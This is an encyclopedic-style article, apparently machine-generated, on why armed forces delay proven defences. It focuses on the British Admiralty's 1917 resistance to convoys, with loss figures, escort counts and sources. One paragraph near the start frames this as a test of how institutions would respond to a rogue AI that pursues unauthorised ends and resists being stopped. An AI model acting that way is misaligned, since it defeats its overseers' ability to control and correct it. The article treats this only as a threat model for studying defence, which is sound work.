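# Wartime delays in adopting proven defenses such as convoys and radar

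## What counts as a delayed defense in wartime

Armed forces fighting for survival have often been slow to adopt defenses that they had good reason to trust. Most of the known cases come from the two world wars and involve the protection of merchant shipping, radar and anti-submarine aircraft. Cases from later wars involve mine-resistant vehicles and drone defense. Historians most often discuss the British Admiralty, the headquarters of the Royal Navy, which refused until late April 1917 to send merchant ships across the ocean in convoys, groups that sail together under armed escort.

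By that month German submarines were sinking ships faster than Britain could sustain. William Sims, an American rear admiral, had just reached London as his navy's liaison and persuaded the British to show him their secret figures. In a cable of 14 April, *Rear Admiral William S. Sims to Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels*, Sims (1917) reported British, Allied and neutral losses of 536,000 tons in February, 571,000 in March and 205,000 in the first ten days of April. (Shipping losses are usually counted in gross tons, which measure a merchant ship's internal volume.) Herbert Hoover, who was running food relief for Belgium, had told Sims that Britain had three weeks' supply of grain, not counting stock in retail stores. Sims added in a covering message that most British officials did not know how bad the situation was.

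Britain's naval leaders knew about the shipping losses. On 26 April 1917, Sir John Jellicoe, First Sea Lord and professional head of the navy, cabled a colleague in Washington that 55 British ships had been lost in a week. He saw no immediate remedy except many more patrol craft, which the navy did not have (Jellicoe 1917, *First Sea Lord Admiral Sir John R. Jellicoe*). The same day, Admiral Duff gave him a report recommending convoys, and the Admiralty endorsed them a day later (Rickard 2007, *26 April 1917*).

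Convoys were a centuries-old defense. According to *The Victory at Sea*, the memoir Sims wrote with Burton Hendrick after the war, merchants of the Hanseatic League, a federation of north German trading towns, sailed in convoy against Baltic pirates in the thirteenth century, and convoys of 200 to 300 ships were common in the Napoleonic wars. History Today's *Safe Passage* describes British merchants as reliant on convoys between 1803 and 1815, while Napoleon tried to cut the country off from trade. Yet the British navy later resisted convoys for ocean trade even while its own figures pointed to defeat.

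Wartime delays matter to people who worry about rogue AI, meaning an AI system that pursues ends its developers and operators did not authorize and resists or evades being stopped. Some people expect that governments and companies, however slowly they move now, would adopt defenses quickly once the danger from such a system became acute. War is the nearest historical test of that expectation. The usual excuse for not using a safeguard in peacetime is that nobody felt threatened, but an admiralty losing 55 ships a week does not have that excuse.

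### Submarines and radar

Before 1914, customary rules of the sea, which lawyers called cruiser rules, required a warship to stop a merchant ship before sinking it and to protect the lives of the crew. A submarine had to surface to obey them, which exposed it to gunfire when a single shell might cripple it, and it had no room for the people it took off. Unrestricted submarine warfare means dropping these rules and sinking merchant ships without warning. Germany first tried a version of it in 1915 with about twenty boats, but gave it up that September after the sinking of two passenger liners, the *Lusitania* and the *Arabic*, had brought the United States close to war. Germany resumed it on 1 February 1917 with 105 boats. Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, chief of the German naval staff, had argued that losses of 600,000 tons a month would force Britain to sue for peace within six months.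 Sims's figure for early April implies losses of about 615,000 tons a month, and the total for the whole of April was roughly 860,000 tons.

The submarines of 1917 spent most of their time on the surface and dived to attack or to hide. A typical boat made 15 or 16 knots on the surface, but underwater it could keep up 8 knots for only about two hours, or 4 knots for about twenty. An ordinary cargo ship steamed at 8 to 12 knots, so a submerged boat had little hope of overtaking it. The commander had to get ahead of the ship, wait, and fire from a few hundred yards if he could, and he carried only about ten torpedoes. But no ship had a dependable way to find a submarine underwater, and even on the surface the submarine usually saw its enemy first. Sims and Hendrick estimate that in clear weather its lookouts could spot a destroyer, the small, fast warship that hunted it, at fifteen miles, while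 the destroyer's lookouts could spot the submarine at four.

Radar, which armed forces began to bring into service in the 1930s, took away part of this advantage. A transmitter sends out a short pulse of radio waves. When the pulse hits an aircraft or a ship, a small part of it bounces back, and a receiver picks up the echo. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, so the range is that speed multiplied by half the time between pulse and echo. An echo that returns after a thousandth of a second comes from an object about 150 kilometers away. The direction of the echo gives the bearing. Radar works at night and through cloud, and it can find a submarine on the surface, though not one underwater. The echo alone does not show whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. Radar protects people only if an operator reads the echo correctly and tells someone who can act on it.

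### When a defense counts as proven

A defense counts as proven if good evidence that it worked was available to decision-makers at the time. Much of what the Allied navies tried against submarines does not meet this definition. Their barrage across the Strait of Otranto, at the mouth of the Adriatic, caught two submarines in total. Britain in 1917 and the United States in 1918 painted ships in dazzle patterns meant to reduce losses to torpedoes, with inconclusive results in both countries. An officer who hesitated over either measure was not delaying a proven defense.

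Evidence for a defense is also specific to a particular threat, and an enemy can make it out of date. The British hid guns on harmless-looking vessels called Q-ships, which sank two submarines in 1915, but successes became much rarer once the Germans knew of the trick. Openly mounted guns on merchant ships worked well as long as submarines surfaced to attack with gunfire, but they were little help to a crew that never saw its attacker. German submarines sank 29 percent of their British merchant targets without warning in 1916, and 64 percent in the first four months of the 1917 campaign.

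The same caution applies to convoy. Sims and Hendrick concede that the escorts of Napoleon's day faced surface raiders, which had to fight in the open, and that the merchant ships they protected could scatter over the ocean. Convoy's long history is therefore weak evidence that it would work against submarines. Calling it a proven defense in 1917 requires evidence about submarines, and some existed. Troopships and some short-sea traffic were already sailing under escort, and the Grand Fleet, the main British battle fleet, had cruised behind a screen of destroyers for two and a half years without losing a dreadnought to a submarine.

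The phrase "at the time" matters because memoir writers know how things turned out. In a cable of 14 April 1917, Sims urged Washington to send destroyers to patrol the waters west of Ireland, but he did not propose convoys for merchant ships. In *The Victory at Sea*, he opens the chapter on convoy by claiming that "we really had that solution in our hands" all along, and he recalls asking Jellicoe why merchant ships could not have the same protection as battleships. He may well have raised the idea in conversation, but the cable is better evidence than the memoir of what a well-informed officer could see that month.

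### Ignorance, waiting and resistance

"Delay" can refer to three different situations, and only one of them justifies the usual criticism of the organization.

Sometimes a defense is missing because the people in charge do not know about the threat. In June 1915 new minefields appeared in busy waters off the east coast of England, and the Royal Navy at first suspected neutral fishing boats. On 2 July a small coaster accidentally ran down a German submarine off Great Yarmouth. Salvage crews raised the wreck and found six launching chutes with twelve mines in them. Until then, even an energetic administration could hardly have organized a defense against minelaying submarines.

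A reasonable wait for evidence or equipment is different from a delayed defense, because leaders want the measure but cannot yet have it. The wait stays reasonable only while someone is working to end it. In 1914 the commander of the British fleet asked for depth charges, canisters of explosive that go off at a chosen depth. The first effective type arrived in January 1916, ships at first carried two each, and stocks were still small early in 1917. Guns for merchant ships were also scarce, because the army in France and London's anti-aircraft defenses needed guns too. By January 1917 about 1,400 British merchant ships had suitable ones. The priorities are debatable, but the Admiralty was not resisting guns or depth charges.

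Resistance begins when decision-makers have good evidence for a defense and the means to adopt it exist or are within reach, but they still refuse. It often comes from institutional inertia, an organization's tendency to keep its routines, priorities and doctrine despite evidence against them. Resistance need not involve bad faith. Merchant captains in 1917 almost unanimously opposed convoys, and Sims and Hendrick, who thought the captains were wrong, attributed this to a sincere conviction that convoys would lose more ships than submarines were sinking.

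A practical way to distinguish ignorance, shortage and resistance is to ask what would have ended the delay soonest. It would have been information in a case of ignorance, more production in a case of shortage, and in a case of resistance, the people in charge changing their minds or being replaced or overruled. Real cases are mixed, and an organization that is resisting will often say it is waiting for equipment, because that is the most respectable reason to give. The navy did lack destroyers in April 1917, but whether it had too few to escort ocean trade depends on how many ships needed an escort.

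### Five stages, and what a lag measures

Adoption has five stages: evidence for a defense exists, leaders accept the evidence, they order the defense, it comes into general use, and its users become competent. An adoption lag is the time between two of these stages, and the figure means little without both dates.

An invented example shows how much the number can change. Suppose a navy tests a device that warns crews of mines, and the trial ends with convincing results on 1 March of the first year.

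| Stage | Date | Months since the evidence | Months since the stage before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence exists | 1 March, year 1 | 0 | – |
| Leaders accept it | 1 September, year 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Leaders order the device | 1 November, year 1 | 8 | 2 |
| General use | 1 January, year 3 | 22 | 14 |
| Competent use | 1 July, year 3 | 28 | 6 |

The admirals can truthfully say that they acted within two months of accepting the evidence, but a critic can also point out that crews went 28 months without proper protection from a device that worked. Half of those 28 months fell between the order and general use, so a second factory would have done more good than sacking the admirals. The dates are less precise than the table suggests, since "general use" comes earlier if the threshold is half the fleet than if it is nine ships in ten. Leaders may also accept the evidence but hold the measure back on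 purpose, for instance to keep the enemy from learning of it, which lengthens the lag even if no one doubted the device.

Estimates of delay in medicine have the same problem. Writers on health research often repeat that new findings take 17 years to reach clinical practice. Three separate estimates gave that number, but they covered different, partly overlapping parts of the process from laboratory to patient, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

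The length of the delay in adopting ocean convoys depends on the starting date. On 18 March 1915 a German submarine dived under the destroyers guarding part of the Grand Fleet and fired a torpedo, which missed. The battleship *Dreadnought* then rammed and sank it, with no survivors. If that day marks the arrival of good evidence that a destroyer screen worked, the Admiralty took a little over 25 months to endorse convoy, on 27 April 1917. One failed attack is thin evidence, though, and a stricter judge would choose a later date. A defender of the Admiralty might count from 1 February 1917, when Germany resumed unrestricted warfare, which gives about twelve weeks. That figure measures the response to an emergency rather than how long evidence went unused, because the danger became acute on that date but nothing new about convoys became known. Both figures end at the endorsement, before convoys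 were in general use. In his cable of 26 April Jellicoe warned that "new methods", by which he probably meant convoy, would not be effective until July, and that the critical period ran from April to July.

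## How convoys protect ships, and what was known before April 1917

A group of ships is much harder for a submarine to find than the same ships scattered over the sea, and a submarine that does find the group has to get past its escorts. Many sailors in 1917 thought it was reason enough to reject convoys that a submarine captain who found one would have twenty or thirty targets instead of one, but they gave too little thought to how rarely he would find a convoy.

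### Fewer objects to find

Suppose a submarine's lookout can see a merchant ship 10 nautical miles away. Any submarine within 10 miles of the ship's track, on either side, will then sight it, so the ship is exposed across a band 20 miles wide. Twenty independents, meaning merchant ships that sail without escort, are exposed across bands with a combined width of 400 miles. If the same twenty ships sail in a convoy 2 miles wide, the band is 22 miles wide, which is the width of the convoy plus 10 miles on each side. On average, a submarine captain would sight the convoy once for every eighteen sightings he would have made of the ships sailing independently.

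Smoke reduces this advantage. A lone steamer makes visible smoke only part of the time, but in a large convoy at least one ship is usually smoking, and a lookout may see the smoke from as far as 40 miles. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, an American analysis of records from the Second World War, gives average sighting ranges under one plausible set of assumptions: 6 miles for a single ship, 11 for a convoy of eight and 23 for a convoy of 64. At those ranges, 64 ships sailing separately can be seen across bands of sea with a total width of 768 miles, while a convoy of 64 can be seen across 46 miles plus its own width, so a submarine still makes only about one-sixteenth as many sightings. The analysis also offers a rule of thumb that sighting range grows roughly with the cube root of the number of ships. By that rule, a convoy of 64 is visible four times as far away as a single ship,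 but there is one group to find instead of 64 ships, which again gives one-sixteenth as many sightings.

Grouping ships also helps a naval staff steer them away from submarines it has located. When hundreds of ships sail independently, the staff knows most of their positions only roughly and has trouble getting messages to them. But it can track a handful of convoys and order any of them to change course.

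Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the War Cabinet, made a related argument in a memorandum in February 1917, before the crisis of April. *Naval Operations, Vol. V* (Newbolt, 1931), the last volume of the official British history, prints much of it. Hankey pointed out that a submarine could wait on one of the Admiralty's prescribed routes for single ships, but its captain could not know when a convoy would sail or which way it would go.

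### Escorts where the submarine has to come

A destroyer near a convoy has a much better idea of where to find submarines than one patrolling open water, because a submarine must come close to shoot. An analysis of ship speed on the website of the US Naval History and Heritage Command treats the submarine's task as getting within about 1,000 yards of its target undetected. Escorts can station themselves around the convoy to cover the approaches to that area. Waters (1978), a former historian on the British Naval Staff, argues in *Seamen, Scientists, Historians and Strategy* that convoy was the only systematic way to find submarines and make them fight, although generations of officers looked down on it as merely defensive.

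A submarine captain usually got only one attack on a convoy. Once he had fired, the escorts knew roughly where he was, and his boat was too slow underwater to follow the convoy. By the time he could safely surface, it was miles away. When ships sailed alone, he could sink one, wait for the next, and continue until he ran out of torpedoes.

One attack on a convoy does more damage than one attack on a single ship. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* considers a submarine firing from the side into columns of ships, each ship 140 yards long and occupying 800 yards of its column. A torpedo fired at random has a 17.5 percent chance of hitting a ship in the first column and a 44 percent chance of hitting one across three columns, about as far as a torpedo with a 5,000-yard range can travel. Four torpedoes therefore make 1.76 hits on average. Because some ships survive a hit, the four torpedoes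 sink one ship or perhaps one and a half, compared with an average of half a ship to one ship in an attack on a ship sailing alone. Columns beyond the third or fourth are out of range, so enlarging the convoy further does not increase the number of ships the same salvo hits.

Together, these estimates put the risk to a ship in a convoy of thirty at roughly a tenth of the risk of sailing alone. Submarines make about a tenth as many contacts, the escorts cut successful approaches by half, and each salvo sinks twice as many ships. Actual losses in waters under American command in early 1942 showed a smaller benefit. Ships in convoy were lost at 4 percent a month and independents at 20 percent, so the risk in convoy was one-fifth as high. Wolf packs, in which the first submarine to find a convoy called in others by radio, may explain part of the gap. These estimates are based on the torpedoes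 and tactics of the 1940s, but the reasoning about sightings holds for any war in which submarines hunt mainly by eye.

### How many escorts a convoy needs

If ships keep a fixed distance from one another, a convoy's area grows in proportion to the number of ships, but its perimeter grows only with the square root of that number. Quadrupling the number of ships therefore only doubles the perimeter.

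In practice the extra length is smaller still, because escorts stand some way outside the convoy. If a circular convoy has a radius of one mile and its escorts are one mile beyond its edge, they guard a circle 12.6 miles around. Doubling the number of ships lengthens that line to 15.2 miles, an increase of 21 percent, while two separate convoys of the original size would need 25.1 miles of screen. A convoy of forty ships therefore needs only a few more escorts than a convoy of twenty. Several British admirals in 1917 thought each merchant ship needed its own escort, and a planner who believes that will conclude that forty ships need twice as many warships as twenty.

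Convoys slow deliveries, though, because ships wait in port for the group to assemble and then all steam at the pace of the slowest. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* estimates that American coastal ships in convoy in June 1943 carried only 69 percent of the cargo they could have carried sailing alone. If convoys lose 4 percent of their ships per month at sea and independent ships are lost at 20 percent, the convoys deliver more cargo per month after about three months and catch up on the total delivered after six or seven. A navy that expected peace within half a year might therefore reasonably do without convoys. The Admiralty did not expect peace that soon. In April 1917 Jellicoe was proposing mammoth unsinkable ships to bring in supplies in late 1918.

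### The evidence by April 1917

The Admiralty already escorted the ships it valued most. Hankey ended his case for convoy by remarking that the navy always used it for the main fleet and troop transports. In late 1914, warships had accompanied 38 ships carrying Australian and New Zealand troops across the Indian Ocean. In *The Crisis of the Naval War*, Jellicoe (1920) counts the safe passage of millions of men across the Channel among the navy's achievements. The Grand Fleet's record behind its destroyer screen also suggested that escorts protected ships.

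These cases are better evidence for escorts in general than for large convoys of cargo ships with only a few escorts. The Grand Fleet had about 110 destroyers, and its captains had practised keeping formation for years. The main threat to the troop convoy of 1914 was surface raiders.

Regular convoys to protect merchant ships from submarines began in the Baltic, where the British and Russians were attacking the iron-ore trade from Sweden to Germany. In early November 1915 neutral Sweden, at Germany's insistence, started to escort its own ships. German shipowners asked for the same protection, but their navy refused. In April 1916 Prince Heinrich of Prussia, the German commander in the Baltic, approved regular escorts for German ships on the Swedish run, and losses fell steeply from the previous year. The British Admiralty could see only part of this because it lacked the enemy's shipping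 figures, but it knew how its own submarines were faring.

The trade with Holland supplied evidence closer to home. In the summer of 1916 the Germans captured two British steamers on the route, which passed close to their base at Zeebrugge. From 26 July British ships crossed in groups, usually of four to nine, each escorted by a light cruiser and four destroyers. According to Newbolt, the traffic lost only one ship between then and 1 February 1917, the *Colchester*, which failed to appear at its meeting point with the escort on a dark September night. The local commander responded by replacing convoys with destroyers that patrolled sections of the route, but he returned to direct escort about a month later. The record was excellent, but each group had five warships for as few as four merchant ships, so it could not reassure anyone who doubted that a small escort would be enough.

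The coal trade from Britain to France answered that doubt. It had suffered badly in late 1916, and at French request the navy began to group the colliers in what it called "controlled sailings". Newbolt dates the system to 7 February 1917, other accounts have the first convoy crossing on 10 February, and Waters puts its introduction at the end of 1916. Newbolt's monthly figures begin in March:

| Month (1917) | Ships in controlled sailings | Ships lost | Loss rate |
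|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1,200 | 3 | 0.25% |
| April | 1,383 | 2 | 0.14% |
| May | 1,433 | 4 | 0.28% |

Twenty-six armed trawlers covered all three routes. On the longest, from Cornwall to Brest, three trawlers usually escorted a group that might number twenty ships. German submarines made nearly 200 attacks in the Channel area during March and April, and only about twenty of them were on the grouped colliers. The colliers could make most of the crossing at night, whereas an ocean convoy would spend at least two days and nights in the danger area. Darkness alone does not explain the difference, because submarines also made many of their attacks on lone ships at night.

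Newbolt also writes that the trawlers protected over 4,000 crossings in the quarter that ended in April. In his own table, the crossings for March, April and May add up to 4,016, so he may have counted May, which had not yet begun when the Admiralty made its decision. The total for March and April, five losses in 2,583 sailings, is a safer estimate of what Jellicoe's staff could have known.

Admirals also cited convoy failures. Sir Henry Oliver, the chief of the war staff, told ministers in November 1916 that the French had lost two or three ships in the Mediterranean when they escorted more than one at a time. On 23 April 1917 Jellicoe reported that the trial convoys to Scandinavia had already lost two ships. Neither report included the number of ships that had sailed, which was needed to calculate a loss rate.

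By the spring of 1917, there was good evidence that convoys protected merchant ships on short crossings, and a strong hint that they would also do so on the ocean, where nobody had yet tried them for ordinary trade. If the Holland record is enough, the evidence existed by 31 January 1917, about twelve weeks before the Admiralty endorsed ocean convoys on 27 April. If only the record of the thinly escorted colliers is enough, the evidence existed by 31 March, less than four weeks before the endorsement. Both figures understate the delay, because the Admiralty could have tried a small convoy of cargo ships much earlier, and by not doing so it postponed the evidence against its own policy.

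### What the later totals add

Decision-makers in April 1917 did not yet have the figures that now make the case for convoys look overwhelming. Most of those figures came from the following eighteen months.

| Traffic | Period | Sailings in convoy | Ships lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French coal trade | March–August 1917 | 8,825 | 14 | 0.16% |
| French coal trade | February 1917 to the end of the war | 39,352 | 53 | 0.13% |
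| Atlantic crossings | May 1917–November 1918 | 16,539 | 154 | 0.93% |
| Home waters and Atlantic | February 1917–October 1918 | about 84,000 | 257 | 0.31% |

The first row is a count attributed to Jellicoe, and it fits Newbolt's figures for March to May. Both coal-trade rows count crossings, so a collier that made ten trips is counted ten times. Each crossing exposed a collier to submarines for only hours, while an Atlantic voyage lasted far longer, which is one reason the loss rate in the third row is higher. The 154 ships lost on the Atlantic route include 16 that sank from ordinary hazards of the sea and 36 that had fallen behind their convoys. Excluding both groups, the loss rate is 0.62 percent.

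The last row, from Waters, covers ships that submarines torpedoed; mines sank another five. It mixes long and short voyages, and Atlantic crossings make up only about a fifth of the total. Submarines sank 1,500 independents over the same period, but comparing that number with 257 doesn't show relative risk without knowing how many independents sailed. The Scandinavian trade offers a better test because the route stayed the same. Waters gives its loss rate as 25 percent in the quarter that ended in April 1917 and 0.24 percent after that.

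Sinkings fell sharply from the middle of 1917 even though the number of German submarines at sea rose to its maximum at the end of the year, according to Waters (2023) in *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*. Waters found this around 1950 when he plotted quarterly sinkings against the number of submarines at sea. He could not explain the fall by the number of warships and aircraft or by their weapons until he added a curve for the number of ships sailing in convoy, which explained it. By November 1917, 90 percent of ocean-going ships sailed in convoy.

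### Mathematics that nobody used

Rollo Appleyard, an electrical engineer serving as a naval reserve officer, wrote a mathematical analysis of how to defend ships in convoy, which the Admiralty printed early in 1918. Nobody acted on it, and Waters found it in the Admiralty's vaults after the Second World War. Between the wars, neither the Admiralty nor the Air Ministry studied how the Allies had defeated the submarines, and the people who had been involved left or retired.

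The physicist P. M. S. Blackett became director of naval operational research in January 1942, but his group did not establish until 1943 that large convoys were safer than small ones. According to an account published by the Naval Submarine League, an American association, Blackett compared convoys of various sizes and found that the number of ships lost per convoy was nearly the same regardless of size, so a ship in a large convoy ran a smaller risk. The finding contradicted professional doctrine, but Waters points out that the unstudied records of 1917 and 1918 already proved it.

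American data from the same period show the same pattern. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* examined 114 transatlantic convoys that passed through the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. Convoys of 10 to 29 merchant ships lost an average of 0.9 ships each, while convoys of 30 to 49 and of 50 to 69 lost 1.0. Convoys in all three groups averaged six or seven escorts. A ship in the largest convoys was about a third as likely to be lost as a ship in the smallest.

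The advantage of a large convoy depended on how submarines attacked it. German captains at the time tried to slip inside a convoy and pick their targets. Standing off and firing salvos into the mass of ships would have better suited an attack on a large, dense convoy. In *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025) used a simulation to check British wartime studies of this method and confirmed them.

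Poor bookkeeping hid some of the benefit in both wars. As Waters explains, the staff recorded a ship as a convoy loss if it had set out in a convoy, even if it no longer had an escort when a submarine sank it. Suppose 1,000 ships set out in convoy and 100 of them become separated from their escorts. Submarines sink 5 of the ships still under escort and 10 of those that have separated. Another 500 ships sail alone, and submarines sink 25. If the separated ships are counted as unescorted, the loss rate is 0.6 percent with an escort (5 of 900) and 5.8 percent without one (35 of 600), so sailing without an escort is about ten times as dangerous. If they are counted as convoy ships, the rates become 1.5 and 5 percent, and sailing without an escort appears only a little over three times as dangerous.

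Winston Churchill noticed the problem early in the Second World War, when he was the minister in charge of the navy. He asked why a convoy bound for Gibraltar had lost a ship, and learned that the escort had turned back at 47 degrees north under standing orders and the convoy had gone on without it. Churchill replied that the ship was therefore not in convoy, and ordered the staff to compile figures that showed the value of an armed escort. The staff did so for some months until, by Waters's account, the scientific adviser Frederick Lindemann restored the old method over their objections.

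Waters believes that the muddled figures led the navy, throughout the war, to leave out of convoy ships that should have been in one. Properly counted, he writes, ships sailing independently seldom had less than twice the loss rate of ships in convoy, and often had ten to twenty times the rate. The error was serious because a sunk ship could carry no more cargo for the rest of the war, while a delay only made a cargo late. The Admiralty did not understand this, he says, until early 1943.

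Lindemann's method has some merit. If escorts habitually turn back halfway, the losses that follow are part of the convoy system's results, and a shipowner would want to know about them. But the navy was deciding where to send its escorts, so it needed to know how much safer a ship was while it had one. Waters was also hostile to Lindemann, whom he calls an "evil genius", and when he told the story he did not know whether the file with Churchill's minute still existed.

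## Why the Admiralty refused ocean convoys, and how the decision was reversed

On 2 November 1916 David Lloyd George, then secretary of state for war, asked a meeting of ministers and admirals whether three warships could escort a dozen merchant ships. Jellicoe, who still commanded the Grand Fleet, replied that merchant ships would never keep close enough together for a few destroyers to screen them. He also thought a convoy would be too big a target. Walter Runciman, the minister for trade, objected that every ship would have to move at the pace of the slowest. The navy's leaders held their own conference on submarines the next day, and according to Newbolt nobody there mentioned convoys.

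In a January 1917 pamphlet, the naval staff advised merchant ships to sail singly whenever possible, arguing that a larger group gave a submarine a better chance of success and made the escort's work harder. Jellicoe, who had become First Sea Lord the month before, inherited this view but held it less firmly than his staff did. He warned them that they might have to convoy some Atlantic ships to protect them from the *Moewe*, a German surface raider. When Oliver answered with a list of difficulties, Jellicoe noted that the question should come up again if necessary.

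### The objections, and how they held up

The staff objected to convoys as large targets partly because of how submarines had fought in 1916. The pamphlet's advice relied on a merchant ship's gun to drive off a surfaced submarine, but guns were little help against torpedoes, which Jellicoe said came into general use in March 1917. Submarines then made few attacks on the grouped colliers of the French coal trade, which were a direct test of the staff's objection. By the end of April, Admiral Duff, who directed the Admiralty's Anti-Submarine Division, had also lost faith in the alternatives to convoy. He told Lloyd George that zigzagging and sailing without lights protected a lone ship less than he had believed.

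Duff had long thought that a convoy would be more dangerous than sailing alone unless the ratio of escorts to merchant ships was very high. Other officers agreed. As late as April, Admiral Pears at Invergordon wanted no more than four or five merchant ships in a convoy. Admiral Nicholson at Grimsby preferred to give each of the more valuable ships its own trawler and let the rest sail alone. Coal convoys with only a few trawlers as escorts were already showing that a high ratio was unnecessary.

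The doubt that merchant ships could keep station in a convoy deserved more respect, because it came from seamen. Jellicoe wanted the ships to steam close together in several columns and turn on a signal, so that a few destroyers could cover the flanks. In February 1917 the naval staff asked the masters of cargo steamers in the London docks whether they could keep station in a convoy of 12 to 20 ships. They all said no. Many of their deck officers had left for the naval reserve, their engineers were inexperienced, much of the coal was poor, and their engine-room telegraphs were too crude for small changes of speed. When pressed, the masters said that two ships could manoeuvre together safely, or possibly three. Other masters later said the same.

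The Admiralty had good reason to listen to these men, but it asked for their opinion instead of arranging a trial. It also asked them about a standard of drill that, by Jellicoe's own description, approached that of a battle squadron. The colliers crossed the Channel in rough formation and came to little harm. On 1 May the Admiralty sent Washington an outline plan for the North Atlantic, which is printed in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *British Admiralty Memorandum Concerning Convoys from New York and Ports Northward*. The plan required only modest additions, namely voice pipes from the bridge to the engine room, fog buoys and one signalman for each merchant ship. A naval officer in one of the ships would act as commodore, with three signalmen and three wireless operators. A trial convoy from Gibraltar in May showed that ordinary crews could manage, and Jellicoe credits them with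 achieving far more than they had thought possible.

Convoys slowed deliveries, and nobody found a way to prevent this. Hankey argued in February that the existing system was slow too, because ships took long detours and the navy often closed ports. He suggested leaving fast ships out of convoys and sorting the others roughly by speed. The May plan followed the first suggestion by excluding ships of 12 knots or more, and it assumed an average of 9 knots for the rest.

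Britain could also recover shipping capacity by shortening voyages. Early in May Sir Leo Chiozza Money, a junior minister, calculated that 1,200 ships would be enough if 24 of the 30 million tons of necessary imports came from North America. Britain had 1,750 merchant ships in commercial traffic. If convoys had cut each ship's deliveries by 31 percent, as they did on the American coast in 1943, the same imports would have required about 1,740 ships. The closeness of the two totals is a coincidence, and the Ministry of Shipping had already been moving ships to the American route for months. But the figures suggest that Britain had enough ships to bring in the necessary imports despite convoy delays.

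Admirals also expected convoys to congest the ports where they arrived. Hankey thought that falling imports and mobile battalions of dock labor would solve this problem, and he was probably right about the large ports. But Lerwick in Shetland, where the Scandinavian convoys gathered, did become congested, as the admirals had feared. The navy had meant to limit those convoys to six or eight ships, but in the bad weather of autumn 1917 so many ships waited in the harbor that some convoys sailed with thirty or forty.

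One argument against convoys was that a lone ship striking a mine would reveal the minefield to other ships, while a convoy might lose several ships before any could turn. Hankey proposed routing convoys through water too deep for mines and sending minesweepers ahead of them elsewhere. German submarines persistently mined the approach to Lerwick, but Waters's totals for home waters and the Atlantic include only five convoyed ships sunk by mines. The danger from mines was therefore small compared with the danger from submarine attack, which convoys reduced.

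Newbolt regards American neutrality as the greatest difficulty. International law allowed a country at war to assemble a convoy in a neutral port, but the American government could have refused, or made the work impossible through its port officials. The Admiralty could not avoid this risk at New York until 6 April. But neutrality was a reason to start somewhere else, and the Admiralty had ports within the British Empire at Halifax, Sydney in Nova Scotia, Gibraltar and Sierra Leone. It ran convoys from all four before the end of August.

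Many officers preferred to attack. Davison (2005), in *Auxillium ab Alto*, describes a navy that had expected a quick, decisive battle and grew frustrated when the German fleet stayed in port. The navy was under constant pressure to use its ships offensively. Even Jellicoe, who complained about that pressure, lists fewer chances to attack submarines among the disadvantages of moving destroyers from Portsmouth to convoy work. But searches of the open sea found few submarines. In June 1917 British aeroplanes and seaplanes flew 75,000 miles on anti-submarine patrol and sighted 17 submarines, or one for every 4,400 miles. Hankey judged that patrols gave "little more than nominal" protection on the deep-sea routes.

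### How many ships, and how many escorts

Jellicoe's main objection was the shortage of escorts. At the end of February 1917 he could find 40 destroyers and sloops (small warships slower than destroyers) for general convoy or patrol work: 14 destroyers at Devonport, 12 sloops at Queenstown in Ireland, 6 sloops taken from minesweeping and 8 destroyers borrowed from the Grand Fleet. His staff estimated that the homeward Atlantic trade alone needed 81, plus 48 trawlers for the slow ships from Gibraltar. They also wanted cruisers or armed merchant ships to guard each convoy against surface raiders in mid-ocean.

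| | Destroyers and sloops | Ocean escorts |
|---|---|---|
| Staff estimate, homeward trade | 81 | 50 |
| Staff estimate, outward trade | 44 | 12 |
| Staff estimate, both | 125 | 62 |
| Available early in 1917 | 40 | 18 |
| In use late in 1917 | 116 | 42 |

The last row comes from *Appendix A Convoy System*, the statistical appendix to Newbolt's history. The figure of 116 is for November, when convoys were running in both directions, and includes some small patrol boats. The figure of 42 ocean escorts is for December. Jellicoe's staff had therefore estimated the needs of a complete system quite well. If anything, their estimate for destroyers was low, because the navy had to assign 170 vessels to keep 116 at work.

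Because of inflated shipping figures, people had meanwhile come to believe that convoy was impossible. To discourage the Germans, the Admiralty published weekly totals of ships entering and leaving British ports that counted every call by every coaster and short-sea trader of 300 tons or more. The totals were about 2,500 movements a week in each direction according to Newbolt, or 2,400 according to *Convoys in World War I*, which puts the implied burden at 300 ships a day in need of an escort.

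Commander Reginald Henderson, an officer in Duff's division, checked the figure with Norman Leslie of the Ministry of Shipping. The ministry needed to know where each cargo ship was to use it, so it had a list of actual arrivals and departures in the ocean trades. These came to between 120 and 140 a week, or at most 20 a day. A careful reader could have suspected the error without the list, because the peacetime average for British ocean-going ships was under 200 a week each way.

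The May plan for New York and the ports to its north implies that convoys needed roughly one destroyer for every two ships arriving in a week. The planners expected 158 eligible ships in June, or about 37 a week. They proposed a convoy every four days, with six destroyers to meet each one, and estimated that 18 destroyers could do this for traffic in both directions.

| Assumed ocean arrivals per week | Destroyers needed at the ratio in the May plan |
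|---|---|
| 120 | 59 |
| 140 | 68 |
| 2,500 | about 1,220 |

In April 1917 Britain had 279 destroyers in home waters. Convoy would have required more than four times that many if the published figure had been correct, but it required only about 70 based on the true figure. Newbolt also gives 70 as the number needed for a comprehensive system.

The correction mattered to Duff, who told Lloyd George that the number of ships was more manageable than he had thought. But it does not explain the whole delay. Nobody who believed that 2,500 ships arrived each week could have estimated that 81 escorts would be enough. If Jellicoe is right that his staff produced that estimate around the end of February, somebody at the Admiralty was already using a realistic count two months before the reversal, though Jellicoe may have misremembered the date. Even after the correction, the navy was about 40 destroyers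 short of a full convoy system, so Henderson and Leslie had reduced an impossible task to one that the navy could complete in stages.

Jellicoe considered introducing convoys in stages, by taking the navy's fast small craft off patrol to escort part of the trade. He rejected this because the remaining ships would have had no protection, and nobody would have been on the trade routes to pick up their crews. In May he accepted this same trade-off. By his own account, the first convoys took all the available destroyers and most of the sloops, and ships outside them had little protection.

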